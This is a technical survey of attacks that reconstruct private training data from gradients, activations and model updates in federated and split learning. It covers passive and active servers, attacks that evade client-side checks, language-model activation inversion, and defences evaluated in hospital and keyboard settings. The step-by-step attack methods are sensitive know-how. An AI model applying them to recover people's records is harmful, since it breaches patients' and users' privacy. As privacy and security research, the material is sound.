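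Reconstruction by search becomes less accurate as batches and images grow. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the reconstruction error that rises with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the search objective is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not true of deep networks in general. Because the limit is only an upper one, a large batch might also still be easy to attack. The paper argues more convincingly that different images produce similar gradients when the model is well trained or the images share a label, so the attacker has less information to tell them apart.

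An attacking server can narrow the search with a generative prior, a generator $G$ trained on other data to turn a short list of numbers $v$ into a realistic picture. The server then looks for the $v$ whose picture $G(v)$ gives the gradient it received, rather than adjusting every pixel. One variant also adjusts the generator's weights, and another trains a separate model to turn gradients into images.

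The results look better, but sharpness is poor evidence of a leak. Guo, Wang and colleagues rate the first variant's images as high in visual quality but say that they match the originals only in general content. A face generator always produces a face, even if the gradient contained too little information to identify one. As in model inversion, the image may therefore resemble the victim or only a typical member of the same class.

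An attacker can recover the original pixels by adjusting the generator's weights. However, Guo, Wang and colleagues found that these methods depend on the sigmoid, an older activation function that modern image models rarely use between layers. They advise designers to avoid the sigmoid.

### Modern image models

Valadi and colleagues studied how well the search works on networks that people would deploy in practice. Their study, since revised, gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The server knew the labels, and in almost all tests the client took one step on a single image. But they excluded learned priors because a server may have no images resembling the client's.

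The outcome depended heavily on normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread. A batch normalisation layer calculates the mean and spread from the current batch in training mode, but uses stored averages in inference mode. Valadi and colleagues argue that inversion is harder in training mode because the image the attacker wants to find also determines how the network rescales it, whereas stored averages keep the rescaling fixed. Real clients that train with active batch normalisation use training mode, so results from an attack that works only in inference mode overstate the danger to them.

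Batch normalisation can also help the attacker. Clients often send the stored averages along with their update. With the default setting, a client's new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the average of its batch. The server knows both the old and the new value and can solve for the third:

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

It can then require that its reconstruction have the same statistics. This works exactly only when the client takes a single step.

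Valadi and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, using batches of 16 small images. They recovered recognisable content when the network normalised before each convolution, but not when it normalised afterwards. The second version became vulnerable in inference mode. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical, the best attack scored 0.054 on the vulnerable version and 0.041 on the resistant one. These scores barely differ, so the distinction between the two versions depends on how the recovered images looked to the researchers.

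They then tested larger classifiers on single ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Only the reconstruction from Swin-T, an image transformer, showed some coarse structure and colour, and adding a second image to the batch reduced it almost entirely to noise. Reconstructions from its successor SwinV2-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T showed faint overall colour, while those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost pure noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack in training mode.

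A failed attack could simply mean that the search got stuck, so the study includes a feasibility probe. The researchers, who have the true image $x^*$, move from random noise $x_0$ to the true image in a straight line:

$$x(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

At intervals along the line, they check whether a step towards the true image improves the match between gradients more than any of ten random steps of equal length. If a random step often does better, an attacker who starts from noise has nothing to guide them towards the image. For the detector YOLOv8-nano in training mode, at least one random step did better at 97% of the points. In inference mode none did, and the attack recovered a faint but visible image.

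Passing the probe does not mean an attack will succeed. On small images, a step towards the target was nearly always best for ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, but both still resisted the attack, probably because many different images match their gradients about equally well. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the probe found no obstacle for any model, even the resistant ones, so it does little to explain the ImageNet results.

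In another test on small images, the researchers started the search from a noisy copy of the true image. For resistant models, the final picture was only about as good as this starting point. This suggests that with a strong prior, most of the detail would come from the prior rather than the gradients.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that such inversion is improbable in modern image classifiers and detectors, even with one image per batch. That is plausible for the configurations they tried, but each test used a single target image, and they chose the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They also warn that common medical set-ups, with small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. A hospital therefore can't infer from the ImageNet results that its model is safe.

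### Why exact recovery and failed searches are compatible

One group recovers nearly all of 128 ImageNet photographs, while another, using the same kind of pictures but a very different network, can barely recover one. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron has a separate weight for each pixel, so each neuron's gradient contains a scaled copy of an image or a mixture of a few. A convolutional layer moves one small filter across the whole picture and sums the gradient contributions from every position, so dividing out the scale would return a mixture of small patches. Image transformers also apply the same weights to every patch of a picture.

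The methods also differ. Division and subtraction solve equations that have an exact solution, and the server can confirm each step. A search has to work through a deep network and may end at a wrong image with a similar gradient. Its failure does not show whether a more direct calculation would work on another model.

Guo, Wang and colleagues define closed-form attacks as those in which a malicious server alters the model, and consider them easy to detect. Valadi and colleagues exclude such attacks for a similar reason. But SPEAR and the passive version of peeling don't need to alter the model, so a client that inspects it would find nothing wrong.

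The network's first layer is therefore a better guide to the risk than the type of data. Designers rarely use a two-layer fully connected network to classify photographs, but it is an ordinary choice for tables of patient records or sensor readings, and peeling recovered complete batches of 64 rows of motion data.

### Updates after several local steps

In FedAvg, the server sees only the total change from all of a client's local steps. With plain gradient descent, the change in neuron $j$ of a fully connected first layer is

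$$\Delta w_j = -\eta \sum_t \sum_i c_{ijt}\,x_i \qquad\qquad \Delta b_j = -\eta \sum_t \sum_i c_{ijt}$$

where $t$ counts the steps. If only one sample activates the neuron during the whole of local training, the ratio of the two changes is still exactly that sample. Several local steps therefore don't remove the leak altogether, but they make isolation rarer, because the neuron meets more samples and its weights keep changing.

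Subtraction is much harder under FedAvg. To work out what a recovered sample contributed to other neurons, the server would need the client's weights at each intermediate step, which it never sees. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the extension to FedAvg for future work.

An attacker can search for a client's data by simulating local training on candidate data and comparing the resulting weight changes with the client's. Dimitrov and co-authors recovered data this way in 2022, after the client had made several passes over it. In the more realistic FedAvg settings that Guo, Wang and colleagues tried, however, local training alone was enough to resist the search. They recommend large batches and several local steps as part of a defence. These are sensible defaults and save bandwidth, but they don't guarantee that any particular record is protected.

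### Text, adapters and reinforcement learning

Text gives an attacker an advantage that images don't, because every token comes from a known vocabulary. McMahan and colleagues observed that the gradient of a simple word-list model shows which words a user typed. Transformers process tokens as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent them, and the weight gradient of a linear layer consists of linear combinations of that layer's inputs. At the first such layer, the server can discard every token in the vocabulary whose embedding lies outside the space that the gradient spans. It then has to put the remaining tokens in order. *TIGER* (2026) develops this kind of attack for a passive server, which it describes as more realistic than a malicious one that clients might detect.

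The method requires that the gradient have enough independent directions to cover all the tokens. Low-rank adapters, which many people now train in place of a whole model, often violate this condition. An adapter adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two thin matrices,

$$W' = W + PQ$$

where $Q$ has only $r$ rows. The gradient of $Q$ therefore spans at most $r$ directions. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, point out that DAGER, an earlier attack on text models, works only if the number of tokens does not exceed $r$. With a rank of 16, that would be about one sentence.

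Guo, Wang and colleagues could reconstruct low-resolution images from adapter gradients, but not high-resolution ones. Badiya and colleagues noticed that the wrong patches, or the right patches in the wrong places, can give nearly the same gradient as the true image. They used a generative prior and had the server prescribe extra trainable weights that record each patch's position. This raised the SSIM by 0.45 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. It also helped with faces of 128 by 128 pixels and cars of 64 by 64. They call these images high-resolution, although both sizes are well below the 224 by 224 pixels common for ImageNet.

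Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture before training and then follows the protocol. But the server adds these weights to expose more information, which puts it close to an active attacker. Their study shows that using adapters does not by itself protect privacy. This matters for projects such as US cancer centres' plan to combine adapters for a medical model, although nobody in these studies attacked that system.

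Reinforcement learning has another kind of ambiguity. An agent learns from steps that consist of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. In the variant that He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attack, agents share gradients of a network $Q$ that estimates the value of an action:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s, a) - y\big)^2 \qquad\qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{-}(s', a')$$

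Here $\gamma$ discounts future rewards, and $Q^{-}$ is a copy of the network that stays fixed during the step. The reward and the next state enter the gradient only through the single number $y$, so a high reward followed by a poor state can give the same gradient as a low reward followed by a good one.

He and Anle use prior knowledge to narrow the possibilities. They penalise unusual states and impossible rewards, and train a model of how the environment reacts to an action. They assume the attacker holds data amounting to 0.3% of the training set. The attack accurately reconstructed single steps of the video game Pong, but batches of more than three steps often produced unusable noise. It worked better on a simulated hopping robot, whose state is a short list of numbers.

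An attacker can reconstruct the state and action from the gradient. To separate the reward from the next state, the attacker must rely largely on knowledge of the environment, because the gradient contains only their combined value. If the rules of a game are public, an agent loses little privacy through such a reconstruction. With medical treatment records, the state and action alone could be sensitive.

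### Sending only part of the gradient

Clients that keep only the largest entries of a gradient save bandwidth and might also leak less. Ren and Zhang (2026) tested this in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, using a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. Pruning 90% of the entries lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.2% to 89.7%. The table shows the average SSIM of the images that three attacks reconstructed.

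| Attack and data | Full gradient | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search (Zhu), CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Search with smoothness penalty (Geiping), CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Generative attack CI-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CI-Net, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| CI-Net, ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Pruning defends very well against the two older attacks, but CI-Net still recovers close copies of the small images. Ren and Zhang mention no adjustment for pruning, so an attacker who allowed for the missing entries might do better still.

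Such an adjustment is simple. The basic search treats each zero in the message as a real value and tries to reproduce it. An attacker who knows about the pruning can compare only the set $S$ of entries that the client actually sent:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_{i \in S} \big(\nabla_w \ell(x, y; w)_i - g_i\big)^2$$

Pruning a gradient leaves the surviving entries exact, and there are usually many of them. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so roughly 1.1 million entries remain after 90% pruning, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values. Because the equations are not linear, having more equations than unknowns doesn't ensure a unique solution, but pruning alone is no reason to expect that the image can't be recovered. In a fully connected first layer, dividing a surviving weight entry by the same neuron's bias entry still gives one of the image's values, provided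 the bias entry has also survived. Entries from other neurons may supply the values that are missing.

Some compression schemes, such as the one in Lidin and colleagues' run, also carry most of the omitted entries over to later messages. This makes an attack harder by delaying the information and mixing it with that of later batches, but it doesn't permanently remove the information. Similarly, rounding the entries to a few bits blurs the values but sets no limit on what the server can infer from many of them.

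Ren and Zhang propose a different defence, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient. It reduced CI-Net's score on CIFAR-10 to 0.24, or to 0.08 with stronger noise, and lowered accuracy by about one to two percentage points. These figures again come from tests against a fixed list of attacks. Noise with a formal guarantee, as in differential privacy, limits what any attacker can learn about a record, even with a method not yet invented.

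### Two Swedish hospitals

A Swedish project shows how such risks affect a decision about real patients. *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report by the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), covers a plan by two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each provider would train on its own records for an agreed number of passes between weight exchanges with a central server. The project tested the set-up without real patient data.

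IMY and the providers identified two attacks, membership inference and model inversion. In both, the attacker is the other provider, which has the combined model and its own records. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, malicious intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls it "possible, albeit cumbersome", and concludes that the providers would be disclosing personal data to each other. They would therefore need a legal basis for the disclosure, and Swedish patient data is generally secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy could apply, and stressed that its conclusion does not extend to every form of federated learning.

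Valadi and colleagues say the project was not extended, and present it as a useful project stopped by fear of gradient inversion. But the regulator was concerned about another client attacking the combined model, so evidence that a server cannot reconstruct photographs from gradients would not have addressed that concern. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that the project used tabular data and that their results may not apply to it.

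The regulator's account of model inversion is open to doubt. In it, an attacker varies a fictional patient's details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a prediction close to 100% may only mean that the details describe someone very ill. As with the warfarin model, the attacker might learn a medical fact that holds for patients everywhere. The inference would be stronger if the model had memorised individual records, which the providers hoped to prevent by limiting training passes.

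The report overlooks that, with only two participants, either provider can subtract its own share from the combined model to get the other's weights. Each provider would then see as much as the server. Whether a provider could reconstruct patient data from those weights would depend on the first layer, the number of records and the amount of local training.

A later article, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health ...*, takes up the privacy problems from the report. Based on experiments with standard textbook models, it describes fully homomorphic encryption as promising. Encryption could hide each provider's weights from the server, but if the providers decrypt the combined model to use it, each still has what it needs for the attacks that worried the regulator.

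## Servers that change the model to expose data

A passive server can recover an exact copy of a sample from the gradient ratio only if some neuron reacts to that sample alone. An active server can arrange this because it chooses the weights that clients use to compute their next gradients. From a single gradient computed on 300 ImageNet photographs, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 12% of the images with ordinary random weights and 98% after adjusting the first layer for the attack.

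### Keeping samples apart

Some attacks change the model's architecture. In 2022, Fowl and co-authors put extra fully connected layers in front of an image model so that the server could recover whole pictures from the gradients. Other attacks alter only the weights. Boenisch and co-authors use "trap weights", in which negative weights outweigh positive ones, so that few samples, often only one, activate any given neuron. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovers about half of the samples in a batch of 100, and a smaller share of larger batches.

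Fowl and co-authors separated samples more systematically. All neurons in their added layer compute the same quantity, for instance an image's brightness, but each has a different threshold. Suppose a batch holds three pictures with brightness 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and three neurons have thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three pictures activate the first neuron, the two brighter ones activate the second, and only the brightest activates the third. Each neuron therefore reacts to exactly one picture more than the next. If that picture contributes equally to both neurons, which the server can ensure through the weights of later layers, subtraction isolates it:

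$$x = \frac{G_j - G_{j+1}}{h_j - h_{j+1}}$$

Here $G_j$ and $h_j$ are again the weight and bias gradients of neuron $j$. The server has to place the thresholds so that most intervals contain one sample, which requires a rough estimate of how brightness varies in the client's data.

A server can also target a single sample. Wen and co-authors set most weights of the final layer to zero, which makes one sample dominate the gradient of the whole batch. With Geminio, an attack from 2025, the server can describe its target in words, such as "human faces". The server trains the model to have a high loss on matching images, so these images produce the largest gradients (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*).

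### The corners of a batch

Attacks that only isolate samples have a geometric limit, which Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, worked out. The convex hull of a batch is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its samples. A sample $x$ that is not a corner of this shape is a weighted average of other samples, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, with positive weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one. For any neuron, it follows that

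$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)$$

If $x$ activates the neuron, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so another sample also activates the neuron. The server therefore cannot choose weights that make a neuron activate for $x$ alone, and such an attack can recover at most as many samples as the hull has vertices.

For $n$ random points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the expected number of vertices grows no faster than $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$. In two dimensions this bound is the cube root of $n$, so a thousand times as many records give only about ten times as many vertices. For any fixed number of features, the recoverable share shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

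This is less reassuring for tables with many columns. The phone motion data set HARUS has 561 features, which makes the exponent 0.996, so the bound grows almost as fast as the batch. But real records are not spread evenly, and Diana and colleagues note that they often lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. In their tests, trap weights recovered only about 2% of 4,096 HARUS records, even over 50 rounds. However, the trap weights method finds vertices by random search, so the low recovery rate may be due as much to poor searching as to a lack of vertices.

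Two parallel boundaries can isolate an inner sample, which a single boundary can't do. Diana and colleagues use this in an attack where the server searches for samples over several rounds, without knowing how the data is distributed. The server starts with evenly spaced thresholds and compares neighbouring neurons to see which intervals contain data. In the next round it divides those intervals further. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

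Peeling gets past the limit by subtracting the outer samples first. It needs only one gradient, so it is the greater danger to phones, which may take part in only one round. An active server keeps peeling from stalling by setting the thresholds so that many neurons react to only a few samples and some react to many, in the proportions that work best for Luby transform codes.

### What recent attacks recover

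The threshold search can reveal that an interval contains data, but not whether it contains one record or several similar ones. This weakness matters for tables. After four rounds on a client's 2,048 census records, the search had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were correct.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that certifies each recovery. Between rounds, the server draws new random weights for the last layer and divides each occupied interval into smaller ones. If every smaller interval holds at most one record, the server can rebuild the old interval's mixture by scaling and adding the new results. If two records still share an interval, the new weights change the proportions in which they mix, so the server can't rebuild the old mixture this way. The proof requires the records in an interval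 to be linearly independent, which identical records are not.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, attack image networks whose architecture they leave intact. The fully connected layers of such networks usually come after the convolutional ones, so the gradient ratio yields an activation $h$ instead of a picture. To get back to the picture, ARES exploits the fact that images compress well, because a small number of frequency patterns can describe most of their content. It looks for a short description $\alpha$ that would produce the observed activation:

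$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\min_\alpha\; \lVert \alpha \rVert_1 + \lVert h - \mu(A\alpha + b) \rVert_2$$

The matrix $A$ combines the layer's weights with the frequency patterns, and $\mu$ approximates the effect of the activation functions. The first term favours descriptions with few non-zero entries. For this to work, the server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the later ones pass their input on unchanged.

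| Attack | Network | Data and batch size | Result | Rounds | What the server must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling | Two fully connected layers | ImageNet, 300 | 98% exact | 1 | Nothing, but it assumes evenly spread features |
| Peeling | Two fully connected layers | HARUS, 512 | 100% exact | 1 | One batch of similar data |
| Threshold search | Two fully connected layers | HARUS, 4,096 | Over 99.9% | 50 | Range of the features |
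| Verifiable attack | Three fully connected layers | Census income, 2,048 | 100%, certified | 12 | Range of the features |
| ARES | Four-layer convolutional network | ImageNet, 256 | 41.6 decibels on average | 1 | Nothing, but it assumes normalised, compressible inputs |

In all these tests, the client sent the gradient of a single batch. The multi-round attacks also rely on the client using its whole data set in each round.

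Peeling recovered over 90% of samples at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the eight data sets when it had a batch of similar data to set the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 99% of samples at a batch size of 350 and 47% at 1,024. Without such a batch of similar data, it recovered only 11% of 300 HARUS records, presumably because motion readings don't fit the assumption that features are evenly spread and nearly independent.

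The ARES result is a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a scale on which a gain of ten decibels means a tenth of the squared error. The best older attack scored 14.9 decibels on the same task. ARES also reached 37.7 decibels on photographs of skin lesions and 33.1 on images of lung and colon tissue, again in batches of 256. These are averages, so they may include both near-perfect copies and failures. Gong and colleagues convert a theoretical squared error of 0.25 into 54 decibels, which is correct for pixel values up to 255 but not for the normalised inputs they assume. The comparison between attacks is therefore more informative than the absolute figures. Gong and colleagues also used much smaller networks than those on which Valadi and colleagues saw passive search fail.

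Local training weakens these attacks without stopping them. Diana and colleagues tried the verifiable attack on a FedAvg client with 1,024 records. After 30 rounds, they recovered about 804 records when the client took two local steps per round, and about 259 when it took 40. The certificate was no longer reliable: about 182 false records passed it in the first case and about 27 in the second. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the client's weights barely moved during local training. In many systems the server sets this rate, and the 2025 paper suggests that an attacker could choose a very low one for this reason.

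### What clients could notice

Added layers are the easiest change to detect. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that when a client loads the weights into its own copy of the agreed architecture, common software either reports an error or ignores the extra layer. Altered weights load normally, but many contain a recognizable pattern, such as convolutional filters that just copy their input.

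Clients can also inspect their gradients before sending them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) introduced a measure that compares, in each layer, the largest gradient of a single sample with those of all the others:

$$\frac{\max_i \lVert g_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

When Wang and Li ran the attack that magnifies one sample, the highest value rose from 0.03 to infinity. It stayed close to zero under the attack with added layers, because that attack separates many samples without amplifying any of them.

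The same 2023 paper presents SEER, an attack designed to pass such checks. The server trains the model together with a secret decoder, which cancels the gradients of all samples except one with a chosen property, such as being the darkest image. SEER can pick out an image from a batch of 512, and neither the weights nor the gradients look unusual on their own.

Wang and Li argue that no attack can be both highly effective and inconspicuous. SEER, they say, depends on batch normalisation, which many modern models avoid, and on clients that take a single step. Batch normalisation makes each sample's gradient depend on the rest of the batch, so the server can aim at the darkest image, and every batch has one. Otherwise it has to fix a brightness range in advance. If the range should catch one of $M$ samples on average, the probability that it catches exactly one is

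$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{M-1} \approx 0.37$$

for large $M$. This is a weaker attack than the original, which succeeds over 90% of the time, but a server that could isolate a patient's scan in a third of its attempts would still be dangerous. Local training is the more convincing obstacle, because it overwrites the weights that the decoder relies on.

Carletti and colleagues tested a defence against four attacks that were supposed to be stealthier, including SEER and Geminio. Each client keeps the last model it trained and compares the new one with it, looking for duplicate neurons, a jump in the loss on its own data, and gradients that suddenly shrink. In simulations with 10 and 100 clients, these checks caught every attack. False alarms stayed below 1% of honest rounds in 19 of 22 set-ups, but reached 34% in one. More cautious thresholds reduced this to about 4% and still caught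 nearly all attacks. At that rate, a client would raise about eight false alarms over 200 rounds, and an operator who sees that many may start to ignore them.

None of the four attackers had adapted to the checks. ARES and the verifiable attack would probably fail them in their current form, because both give all neurons in one layer the same weights. Peeling is harder to detect, since it can keep ordinary random weights and shift only the thresholds. Such a model would perform badly, so its loss would reveal the change in the middle of training, but not in the first round, when every model performs badly.

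Both detection studies used simulated clients, and neither reports a deployed system that runs such checks. Wang and Li's check takes less than a second, but they measured this on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply whatever weights they receive. It is therefore unclear whether clients in real systems check anything beyond the architecture.

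### Proving where a model came from

If clients could verify how the server had produced the model's weights, they would not have to recognise suspicious ones. For example, the server could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each round's model in a public log, and clients could refuse any model that isn't listed. This would prevent the server from sending an altered model to a few chosen victims, as it does in the simulations by Carletti and colleagues, and it would preserve evidence. But the server could also log an altered model and send it to everyone. To expose that, an auditor would have to recompute the average from the clients' updates, which are supposed to stay private.

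Attestation, in which protected hardware proves which code it runs, could show clients that the published averaging code computed the new model from the previous one. The starting weights need separate protection, because the hardware would correctly average updates even to a model that the server had rigged from the beginning. Clients could generate these weights themselves from a public random number, but neither measure protects against a server that follows the protocol and only analyzes the updates it receives.

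### When the server's owner also writes the client software

Gong and colleagues consider a malicious server realistic because clients can't see what happens inside it, and because an intruder with temporary access could carry out the same attack. One objection is that the company running the server for a keyboard app also writes the app, so it could simply have the app upload users' text. The company could also remove any checks from the app, so these checks offer little protection against the company unless outsiders can inspect the software.

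They are more useful against an intruder or a rogue employee who controls the server but can't release a new version of the app. Even the company would find altered weights easier to hide than altered software. A new version of the app reaches many phones, where researchers can examine it, whereas a server can send one phone a special model for a single round.

Hospitals, by contrast, can have someone they trust review the client software, so their checks need not depend on the server's owner, which may be another organisation. They also have more reason to check, because the same few hospitals take part in round after round, which the threshold search requires.

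## Reading inputs and models from activations and logits

In split training, the client sends the server activations, usually a separate set for each image or token. It never sends the gradient of its own weights, so the server can't recover inputs by dividing gradients or peeling them back layer by layer. When clients exchange logits, the server receives even less, only a model's class scores on public data. Both activations and logits leak information, but activations leak far more.

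### Why an activation can identify its input

The server receives the activation $h = f_{\text{head}}(x)$, an encoding of the input $x$, where $f_{\text{head}}$ stands for the client's layers. A server that knows these layers can test any guess $x'$ by computing $f_{\text{head}}(x')$ and comparing it with $h$. A match proves the guess right only if no two inputs share an activation. Activations have plenty of room to differ between text inputs. In the small language model GPT-2, 16 bits are enough to identify a token from the vocabulary of 50,257, yet every layer represents each token by 768 numbers.

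Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's activation at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The probability is over the model's random initial weights. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, in which a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. The vocabulary must be finite, and prompts must have a maximum length. The model's components must be analytic, which means smooth enough to equal a power series near every point. The activation function GELU is analytic, but ReLU isn't because it has a kink at zero. The initial weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution,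 and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random weights therefore also give them different activations with probability one. They then show that this still holds after gradient steps, because those steps can't flatten a region of weights into a set with no volume.

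Real models don't quite meet these conditions. The theorem covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but language models usually train with Adam, a more elaborate method. The theorem also assumes infinitely precise numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last activation has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision, while a prompt of 5,000 tokens can take about 85,000 bits. There are more such prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share the same activation. Among realistic prompts, however, Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared activations in about five billion comparisons.

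Distinct activations also don't guarantee that an attacker can find the input efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SipIt, requires the activations at every position of one layer, which a split-training server receives. Working from left to right, SipIt tries tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. For a text of $T$ tokens, the number of trials is at most $T$ times the vocabulary size. On GPT-2, it recovered 20-token prompts without error in 28 seconds on average, against about 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. If the attacker has only the last token's activation, the theorem implies that the prompt is recoverable in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

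### Rebuilding text from GPT-2's sixth layer

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much text a passive attacker can recover. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its twelve layers. The attacker reads the traffic at the split and holds the publicly released weights of the first six layers, but not the client's fine-tuned version. It also has 32 public documents. Its targets are 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The attack has four steps:

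1. The attacker runs the public documents through its copy of the six layers, which gives 1,024 pairs of an activation $h_i$ and the embedding $e_i$ of the token behind it. It fits a linear map $M$ from activations back to embeddings, with a penalty $\rho$ that keeps the map stable:

$$\min_M \sum_i \lVert M h_i - e_i \rVert^2 + \rho\,\lVert M \rVert^2$$

2. For each activation in the client's traffic, it applies $M$ and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings lie closest to the result.
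3. If it also sees the gradients that the server returns, it replaces half of this list with tokens that the gradients suggest.
4. It builds the text from left to right. At each position it extends its two best partial texts with every candidate, recomputes the activations through its copy of the layers, and keeps the two texts that match the traffic best.

The gradients help because the model's task is to predict the next token. Just before the output layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

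$$\sum_v p_v\, e_v - e_{\text{next}}$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Its opposite therefore points towards the embedding of the token that actually follows. Backpropagation to the sixth layer distorts this signal, but enough survives to suggest candidates. The first token of a document gets no such help, because no earlier position predicts it.

The table shows results for two split points and for two copies of the client's layers, the public copy and the client's own copy after training.

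| Split after layer | Attacker's copy | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Whole documents, activations only | Whole documents, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Client's own | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 | Client's own | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

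With the public weights and a split after layer six, using the gradients raises token recovery from 94.20% to 97.38% and nearly triples the share of documents that the attacker rebuilds exactly. The share of exact documents grows more mostly because all 32 tokens in a document must be correct. If token errors were independent, these accuracies would give about 15% ($0.942^{32}$) and 43% exact documents.

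Counting only exact copies also understates the damage. The first token was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions, and in about a third of these cases the only error was a missing or extra leading space. Such a document counts as a failure even if the rest is correct.

The gain comes from what the gradients reveal about the text. When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker gradients from a different document, token recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly below the result without gradients, because useless suggestions had displaced useful ones. But the comparison keeps the number of candidates equal and does not use the best attack on activations. Averaged over both copies of the layers, a version of SipIt limited to 128 steps per token recovered 96.7% of tokens at layer six without gradients, against 97.8% for the attack that uses them. A client that stopped the server from returning readable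 gradients would therefore gain little protection. At inference, when a finished model answers queries, the activations still leak information even though no gradients are sent.

### When a defence looks better than it is

Politis and Pappas also tested a defence called secret mixup, in which the client blends each outgoing activation with a decoy $d$, a real activation from earlier training data:

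$$h' = 0.75\,h + 0.25\,d$$

The attacks recovered 83–91% of tokens despite the defence, enough to make most passages easy to understand. But none rebuilt more than 1.48% of documents exactly, so the defence looks almost perfect by that measure. Even at 90% accuracy per token, only about 3% of 32-token documents and 0.003% of 100-token documents would come out without an error. A designer can therefore make a defence look stronger on exact matches by testing it on longer texts.

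With secret mixup, the attacks recovered 48–66% of names, down from 67–97%, but they still recovered 94–97% of numbers. In a medical record, those could be doses, dates or test results. The defence also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by 27–32%.

None of the attacks accounted for the decoys. An attacker who knew the method could try to estimate each decoy along with the token, or search earlier traffic for it, so the token figures are a lower limit on the leak. However, the experiments used a small model, short passages and a brief fine-tuning run on 128 documents. Longer training would move the client's layers further from the public weights and might make the public copy less useful to an attacker.

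### Larger models and both ends of the split

Larger models offer no evident protection. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, attacked Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights and Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion. Their server knows the client's layers exactly. It starts from random embeddings $E$ for the whole text and adjusts them all at once until they reproduce the activations:

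$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_E\; \mathrm{dist}\big(f_{\text{head}}(E),\, h\big)$$

It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary. On patient-doctor conversations averaging 112 tokens, the attack recovered 99.5% of the tokens with the largest Qwen3 model and 98.5% with the smallest. The lowest recovery rate was 92.1%, with the smallest Falcon3 model.

The measured recovery rates are better evidence of how well Fan and colleagues' attack works than the exact recovery guarantee they say it inherits from the injectivity theorem. Their claim is too strong because the theorem concerns prompts made of real tokens, while the attack searches through embeddings that belong to no token. The search could stop at one of these embeddings or fail to reach a match.

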